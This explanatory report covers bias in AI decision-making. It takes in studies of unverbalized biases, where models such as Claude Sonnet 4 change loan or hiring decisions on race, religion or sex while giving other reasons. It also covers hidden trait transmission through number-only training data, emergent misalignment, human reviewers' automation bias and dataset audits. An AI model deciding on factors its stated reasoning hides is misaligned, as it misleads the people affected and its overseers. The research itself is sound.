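Karvonen and Marks tested race and sex because researchers already suspected those factors. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated method that proposes factors to test as well as testing them. They looked for unverbalized biases, which are factors that change a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as reasons. The reasoning they checked is text the model writes before giving its decision, unlike a heat map or other post hoc explanation.

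They applied the method to 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B).

To find candidate factors, a program sorted the applications for each task into ten groups of similar ones and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 model read these 30 applications and listed features that might influence a biased person. It was not given any decisions by the models being tested. For hiring, it proposed 260 factors. Another model wrote two versions of an application for each factor, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model rejected factors whose versions also differed in other ways. After this check and the removal of duplicates, 90 hiring factors remained.

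The tested model then decided on both versions of each application. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model accepts only the version with the factor, and *c* the number in which it accepts only the other version. Then

*difference in acceptance rate = (b − c) / n*

*χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)*

If the factor made no difference, *b* and *c* would be about equal. A large χ² means the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing 100 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms, so the researchers divided the 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. They started with about 200 applications and added more in stages, dropping factors that were unlikely to reach significance.

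Another model checked whether the reasoning cited the factor. The factor counted as unverbalized only if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Calling a detail from the application irrelevant to the decision counted as citing it, but just repeating the detail did not.

In the loan task, one factor was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one example, its reasoning treated a debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the other.

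The reported significance level implies that the decision changed in roughly 355 of the 2,500 pairs, about 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against it. Many of these changes were probably random, because they went in both directions and the researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary, so a single changed decision proves little. A loan officer would not see the decision change at all, because each real applicant submits only one version.

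The table gives one example of each main type of bias, along with the religion case.

| Task and model | Version favoured | Difference in acceptance | Factor cited when decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal language | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
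| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Fluent English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Spanish skills | 4.0 points | 11.8% |

One pair of loan applications described a janitor earning $156,564 a year. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 questioned whether a janitor could earn so much, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who read only that one.

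Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Across the three tasks, no unverbalized bias favoured men or the racial majority. Historical discrimination in hiring usually favoured men and white candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An auditor who tested only for bias against women and Black candidates would have found no evidence of it and might have declared these models fair.

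The researchers suggest that later training may have overcorrected for historical bias, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task also covered only one occupation. These results are compatible with the findings about dialect, because a model could favour a Black-sounding name on a résumé and still penalise African American English.

A model that states its biases is not necessarily less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex much more often than the other models, so the method reported few unverbalized biases for it. The same factor can also be hidden in one task and stated in another. Models rarely mentioned the quality of an applicant's English in loan decisions, but in a hiring test where it changed acceptance by 21.5 points, the model cited it in 79% of responses.

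Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. It found 34 of 40 such biases and always identified their direction. When they instructed the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly excluded all 40 cases. The evidence for individual findings is less certain, because a third of the 52 reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Those intervals may be too wide, however, because the data are paired and the technique used to calculate them is normally meant for independent samples. The method can also only find factors that o3 or a person proposes.

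### Training data that look harmless

Even when people can read a whole dataset, they may not be able to predict what a model will learn from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

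A person checking the numbers would have found nothing about cats. This could matter in practice because developers often train models on text from other models. The developers of Qwen2.5, for example, used earlier Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and generate some of it, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights *W₀* unchanged and learns a small addition to them:

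*W = W₀ + (α/r) BA*

The rank *r* sets the size of the matrices *B* and *A*, and *α* scales the update they add to the model's weights. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 values instead of 16 million. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also occurred in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

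The result also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. At rank 32, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the researchers tested the student without the system prompt used in training. This dependence makes accidental transmission less likely, but a developer who tests with a different prompt could miss a trait that users will encounter. Nief and colleagues could not check their explanation on OpenAI's models because the company does not publish the details of its training service. They mostly tested preferences for animals, so their results do not show whether a prejudice against people would pass between models in the same way.

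Training a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave far outside that task, an effect Betley and colleagues (2025) reported and called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies from question to question, so a short test could miss it. None of the training schedules they tried clearly avoided the problem while teaching the narrow task equally well. However, the model's internal response to a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Developers may therefore need to examine the model as well as the new data to anticipate the effect.

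## Why do people who review the outputs miss the error?

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's outputs before acting on them, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. The reviewer sees one decision at a time and can miss a bias, which is a pattern across many decisions that may each look reasonable. If a lender's model approves 52.5% of applicants from one group and 47.5% of equally qualified applicants from another, a loan officer cannot see this gap in any single application.

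### How many decisions reveal a pattern?

To find the gap, the officer would have to keep a record and compare the two groups. The number of decisions needed from each group is roughly

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the approval rates. Setting *z₁* to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%, and setting *z₂* to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With approval rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, *n* is about 1,570.

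An officer who reviews ten applications a day, half from each group, would take 314 working days to collect the 3,140 decisions needed to detect the gap. If only one applicant in ten belongs to the second group, the officer would need about 8,700 decisions, or almost 900 working days. Smaller gaps take longer to detect, because halving the gap quadruples the number of decisions needed. If approval rates were near 50%, it would take about 2,900 decisions per group to detect Claude Sonnet 4's preference of 3.7 percentage points for loan applicants from minority religions.

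The calculation also assumes that the two groups are equally qualified. If they aren't, the officer has to separate the effect of bias from that of qualifications, which takes more data. A company can pool all its officers' decisions, but it is then auditing the system and no longer relying on people to catch errors one by one.

Some biased errors, however, are visible in a single case. Anyone who looks at a white dog labelled "cat" can see the mistake. In experiments, reviewers have often accepted both errors like this and errors that a single case doesn't reveal.

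### Biased recommendations in hiring

The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the same university tested what this review achieves by asking 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for eight high-paid and eight low-paid occupations.

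Each list had five male candidates. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four had equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. They screened one list without help, then three with recommendations that the researchers had set but presented as an AI's. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group. Severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased ones favoured a group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a simulation.

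Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant taking two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of lists on which participants took both white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
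| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants showed no significant preference when they had no recommendations or neutral ones, but when the recommendations were biased, they preferred whichever group the recommendations favoured. The 90% figure makes the effect on individual candidates look larger than it was, because participants could not choose the same number of people from each group. If they took both white men on 90.4% of lists and one on the rest, each white man had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, which is still a very large difference between equally qualified people.

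Each participant saw only one moderately biased list and one severely biased one, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern. On any one list, preferring two white men among four equally good candidates was not clearly a mistake. The university interprets the fact that the rate was 90% rather than 100% as a sign that some people recognised severe bias. Some may have, but others may just have liked a different résumé.

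Thinking poorly of the recommendations did not stop people from following them. Among participants who rated their quality as poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the rate of white-majority choices by 44.6 percentage points. The analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their ratings after they had finished, so they may have formed their low opinion too late for it to affect their choices.

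### Biased diagnoses with heat maps

Clinicians in a 2023 trial, published in the medical journal JAMA, could in principle have caught an AI model's bias in a single case. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed real cases of respiratory failure, judging whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The model supplied its own rating, and half of the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the areas of the chest X-ray it used most.

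The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a map that highlights bones should make a clinician suspicious. Each clinician's cases included three with biased predictions, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary of the trial by AHRQ, a US health agency.

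| Help from the AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help, and the biased models reduced their accuracy to about 62%. The heat maps did not help them recover from this drop. The harm from a biased model was more than twice the benefit from a good one, so a hospital that used both kinds equally often would have been better off with neither.

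Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The published accuracy figures do not show where this failed. Some clinicians may have ignored the map or misread it, while others may have seen that it highlighted the wrong area and still trusted the diagnosis. (Whether explanations can expose shortcuts when specialists examine them is a separate question.)

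### Failing to notice and deferring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The term covers reviewers who don't notice an error, through inattention or lack of knowledge, and reviewers who notice that the evidence conflicts with the output but defer to the machine anyway. Better information could help the first group, but it will do little for the second, who already have the information and don't act on it.

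*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used a task that people could do almost perfectly without help. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples with dark and light cells, and decided from the more common colour whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells. In the first experiment, with 169 students, people who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten, compared with 0.7 for people who worked alone.

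In two online experiments with about 200 people each, the researchers added a second phase in which they switched the AI on or off. The table shows the error rate on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

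The low error rates of people working alone show that participants could see the right answer. Afterwards, 58% of the assisted group in the second experiment and 80.7% of participants in the third said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, so some of them must have followed wrong advice from a system they knew to be unreliable. But someone who caught two of the AI's errors and overlooked eight would also have reported detecting errors, so these answers don't show how often people deferred to the AI on a sample they could see was mislabelled.

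In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. They therefore knew when the AI disagreed with them, and in those cases they changed their answer 32.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed.

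The researchers also varied whether the second answer came from a person or the AI, and how it was labelled. Participants gave way to another person only 11.3% of the time. When people's answers were labelled "AI", participants gave way 31.8% of the time, almost the same rate as for the real AI. When the AI's answers were labelled "human", they gave way 16.8% of the time. Much of the deference therefore depended on participants believing that the answer came from a machine.

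Deferring to the system can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right in 70% of cases, the system is right in 85%, and the reviewer cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong. The reviewer then gets the best average accuracy by accepting every output, including every systematic error. Deferring was not sensible for Vicente and Matute's participants, because people working alone classified about 99% of all the samples correctly and the AI only 83%.

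### Thresholds and effort

Reviewers can also change how much evidence they require, and overall accuracy may not reveal this. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures ability and threshold separately. Let *H* be the share of real signals that a person reports (hits) and *F* the share of non-signals that they wrongly report (false alarms). If *Z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, then

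*sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)*

*threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]*

Suppose two forensic analysts each examine 200 files, half of which match a suspect. The first finds 60 of the real matches and reports 23 false ones. The second finds 77 and reports 40 false ones. Both are right about 137 files and have a sensitivity (d′) of 0.99, but the first has a threshold (c) of 0.24 and the second has one of −0.24. The second analyst makes almost twice as many false accusations, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal this.

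Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found smaller shifts of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, and others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations were readier to say that a theme was present. Their threshold for saying so was 0.19 lower than that of people who had no help, or 0.34 lower if they also saw explanations. Another group explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation. Its threshold did not change significantly, but it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

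Reviewers also seem to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an output if they then have to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. A company that measured only accuracy would not know that its reviewers had become more lenient.

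The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the definitions printed on every screen, most likely because they failed to notice them. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Errors from biased data probably resemble the definition errors more than the spelling errors, because the output looks normal to anyone who does not know what is wrong with it.

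### Bias that outlasts the advice

Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the same error after the AI was switched off, when they had nothing to defer to. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI misclassified 18% of the critical samples without it, compared with 5% for those who had always worked alone. In the third, AI users' error rate barely fell when the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%. Practising alone first did not protect people either, since their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they started using the AI.

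Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned the AI's rule, or they may have stopped looking carefully and been slow to start again. One result favours the first explanation. The unassisted phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so looking carefully could not reveal how to classify them. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of these five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. Inattention alone would have made their guesses more random but would not have pushed them towards the AI's answer.

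Glickman and Sharot measured how bias passes from people to a neural network and back to people. In their face task, exactly half the sets of faces were more sad than happy. The first 50 participants called 53% of the sets sad, and a network trained on their answers amplified this bias, calling 65% sad. New participants started at 49.9%. While they worked with the network, the share they called sad before seeing its answer rose to an average of 56.3% and reached 61.4% in the final block. People who worked with other people's answers showed no significant change.

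The size of the effect depends on the task. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points. Their estimates rose by only about two points. An accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same. Asking reviewers whether a system has affected their judgement may therefore reveal little.

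Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants more often chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

If reviewers gradually come to share a system's errors, those errors become harder to detect. A company can monitor a system by counting how often reviewers overrule it. Reviewers who share its errors will overrule it less often, and the company may conclude that the system has improved.

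### Warnings, bias tests and second opinions

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this with the same tissue samples in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). In the first experiment, with 175 students, they told some that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In a later experiment, with 243 people, they gave a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make errors, and added a group that read the warning but had no help from the AI.

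| Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: none | 29% | 19% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning, never assisted | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the error rate than the accuracy. People told "20% wrong" did better than people told "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people given no information, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

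The general warning gave mixed results. In the second experiment, with 198 people, it lowered errors with the AI from about 30% to about 17%. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced copying. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens this evidence.

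People may already know the information in a warning. Students who had received no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22.3%, fairly close to the true 16.7%, yet they followed its errors more than anyone else. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both assisted groups said they had noticed errors. A reviewer who knows that one recommendation in six is wrong still doesn't know which one to reject. Warnings can also make people lose trust in a fair system, as a warning about bias did in research cited by Vicente and Matute.

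Wilson and colleagues tested a remedy closer to workplace bias training. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked racial groups with high or low status, before they screened résumés. In the paper, taking the test first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs by about 13 percentage points, but none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant. The university reports less cautiously that bias fell by 13%. The test also seems to have changed how people matched groups to jobs in general, but the researchers did not find that it made them better at resisting a biased recommendation.

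Reading arguments for both possible answers may help reviewers catch a system's errors, but researching its answers online may make them more confident in the wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them consult a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants searched online to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

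Reviewers' attitudes to AI may matter more than their pay. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and other differences. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but their overall accuracy was higher. However, fewer than half the participants answered the questions about their attitudes, and the researchers could not assign scepticism at random.

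### Experts and repeated use

Most of these participants were students or paid online volunteers, with little at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this matters a great deal. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts tasks unlike their real work. The studies with experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and the four that found none all had experts and suitable tasks. These counts are a little uncertain, because the review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.

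The bail trial is consistent with this. The Wisconsin judge had real defendants and a professional reputation at stake, and the tool's advice had only a small effect on the judge's decisions. We shouldn't expect most professionals to follow a biased system as closely as the résumé screeners did.

The JAMA trial is the main evidence that experts also miss these errors. Its participants were practising clinicians diagnosing real cases, and biased models still made them considerably worse at diagnosis. However, they were answering a survey and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at it but lowered their thresholds just as much. Those people were not professionals, so this is weak evidence about radiologists or judges. Expertise probably reduces automation bias, but it does not reliably protect against a plausible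 error in a difficult case.

Professionals use a system for months or years, whereas most experiments last less than an hour. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, errors rose between the first and second halves of the assisted phase, so a short test can underestimate the problem. Over time, clinicians can instead start to ignore a system that raises too many alarms. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes trials in which people gain and lose access to a system at different times, to measure how habit changes their decisions. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that the paper reviewed took any account of such changes.

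## What can be found by checking the data before training?

Reviewers encounter a biased error only after a system has learned it. Developers can check the data for the cause earlier, while they can still collect different examples or choose a different label. Some checks require only honest record-keeping. Others involve training a small model, but only to measure the data.

### Documentation

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet of operating characteristics and test results for each part. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that people who create datasets publish one for each dataset. It lists questions for each stage of the work, from the reason for creating the dataset to its later maintenance. Several concern the kinds of bias described so far. Is the dataset a sample of something larger, and how did anyone check that it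 is representative? What is missing from individual records, and why? Did someone observe the data directly, or infer them from something else?

An accurate datasheet could have exposed the problem with the program that chose patients for extra care. It would have listed medical cost as the label and finding medical need as the purpose, and a reader could have noticed the mismatch without running any test. Statistical searches for errors would have found nothing, because the cost figures were correct.

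Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also wanted people, not software, to write the answers, so that dataset creators would think about their methods early enough to change them. When they tried the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if they were in a separate section, so the researchers moved them into the other sections.

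The best evidence on whether developers document their data comes from Hugging Face, a website where they share models and datasets. The site offers a template for a "dataset card", a page describing the data. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets (28%) had a non-empty card in July 2022. By March 2023 the number of datasets had more than tripled, but *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9% had a non-empty card.

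Popular datasets are much better documented. Datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads, and 86 of the 100 most downloaded had cards with every section of the template filled in. But the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in those 100 cards, so a card can be complete and still contain almost nothing about bias. These counts are more than three years old, and practice may have changed since.

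Even a long and careful datasheet contains only what its writers know. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that creators who collect material from websites often have no way to learn the age, sex or race of the people in it. Zech and colleagues could not have listed the different X-ray machines at Mount Sinai in a datasheet, because they learned of them only after their pneumonia study.

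### Datasets that a classifier can recognise

Developers can also test for undocumented differences between datasets. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 well-known image collections and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection a picture came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. If all the collections were fair samples of the same visual world, it should have done little better than guessing.

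Some collections favoured city streets and others countryside, so the researchers repeated the test using only cars cut out of the pictures. The classifier still identified which of five collections a car came from 61% of the time. One collection preferred cars seen from the side, and another had many racing cars. These differences also made classifiers worse at finding pictures containing a car. The average score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

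Developers later built much larger collections, partly to reduce such biases. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He repeated the test on three of them: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from the internet) and DataComp (captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages).

| Test | Collections | Guessing | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, whole pictures | 12 | 8% | 39% |
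| 2011, cars only | 5 | 20% | 61% |
| 2024, YFCC, CC and DataComp | 3 | 33.3% | 84.7% |
| 2024, six large collections | 6 | 16.7% | 69.2% |

Classifiers are now far more powerful, and Liu and He trained theirs on a million pictures from each collection, so the rise does not mean that datasets have become more biased. But people cannot be relied on to see the differences between collections. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the same three collections. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of pictures from a single collection. The classifier could memorise a limited number of training pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new ones.

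Researchers disagree about what the classifier recognises. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and accuracy never fell below 68%. They concluded that the network had learned something about the content. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that it mostly learned the pictures' original size. Developers resize all pictures to the same dimensions before training, but resizing a small picture leaves different traces from resizing a large one.

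They tested this by generating 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and giving them to three networks trained to recognise the collections. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to DataComp. In another experiment, they shrank each real picture, enlarged it again and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the collection about 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

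Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the pictures by content, using a network designed to ignore changes of scale and colour. The groups matched the collections 47% of the time, which the researchers call near chance. This result probably understates how much the collections differ in content, because automatic grouping follows whatever varies most among the pictures, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss smaller differences between collections. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the same network's output, it identified the collection 66.9% of the time, although some traces of size may also have remained in that output.

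The dispute matters less for detecting shortcuts than for judging how well a dataset covers the world. A network can exploit a trace of the original picture size without anyone noticing. The developers who combined COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections needed to know whether a network could tell the collections apart, whatever the reason.

However, a recognisable source is harmless if it has no connection with the label. The test also does not show which collection is closer to reality. Torralba and Efros point out that measuring this properly would require comparing a dataset with the visual world, and researchers could do that only through another dataset, which might also be biased.

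### Measuring which details could become shortcuts

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, also measures the connection with the label. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the width of an image. A model could use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute helps predict the label and the model can infer the attribute from the input. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately, as utility and detectability.

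Utility is the mutual information between an attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

*MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)*

*H(Y)* is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty in bits, and *H(Y | A)* is the average uncertainty left once the attribute is known. In the earlier example of two hospitals, half of the 200 patients were ill, so *H(Y)* is 1 bit. At one hospital 90% were ill and at the other 10%, so knowing the hospital leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the hospital's utility is 0.53. If half the patients at each hospital had been ill, the utility would be zero. G-AUDIT also adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories, so that 1 means the attribute determines the label.

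To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the input. They split the data into parts and predict each part with a network trained on the others, so every example gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. They then calculate the mutual information between the true and predicted attributes.

This calculation can mislead when the attribute and the label are correlated. In the two-hospital example, a network that recognised only illness could identify the right hospital 90% of the time, even if the scanner had no effect on the image. G-AUDIT therefore trains one network on the ill patients and another on the healthy ones. Within each group, illness no longer distinguishes the hospitals, so a network that can still identify the hospital must be using something else.

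*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, showed why this step is necessary. The researchers invented an attribute and assigned it more often to malignant skin lesions than to benign ones, without changing the images. Networks still predicted the attribute well above chance, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the label.

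G-AUDIT does not split the data by label when the label is a consequence of the inputs, as when a model predicts death from a patient's measurements. In such tasks, the split can create false links between inputs. Suppose that injuries and infections are unrelated among patients in general, but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, so injuries and infections appear linked.

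### Year of collection and skin colour

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
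| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A fairness check would rarely include the three riskiest attributes. Each can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image, though none has anything to do with cancer. Networks could still recover the original height and width after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, much as Saleknia and Sabokrou would expect. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how such details can indicate the clinic in a collection from two clinics that used different cameras. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice.

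Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no measurable association with malignancy in these data, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut. A model could still work less well on some skin colours, because utility doesn't measure whether each group has enough examples. The finding also may not apply to other collections. When Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, another set of skin images, they ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern and skin colour second.

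To show what a utility as low as 0.052, on a scale that runs to 1, could mean in practice, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial attribute that a model could not miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They began with a mark that matched the label perfectly, then reversed it in a growing share of the images to lower its utility, and trained a new model each time. They tested each model on images with the same pattern as its training data and on images with the pattern inverted, where every benign lesion had the mark and no malignant one did.

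When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, inverting the pattern lowered the AUC by about 0.2. The AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, and a model that started at 0.90, for instance, would fall to 0.70. The association that caused this drop is weak. If half of all lesions were malignant, a mark with a utility of 0.05 would agree with the label in only about 63% of images.

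The figure of 0.2 is a worst-case estimate rather than a forecast, because a real clinic is unlikely to invert the pattern completely and a camera's traces are harder to detect than a watermark. The worst case could still exceed 0.2, because the calculation treats one attribute at a time and several weak cues can be much stronger when combined.

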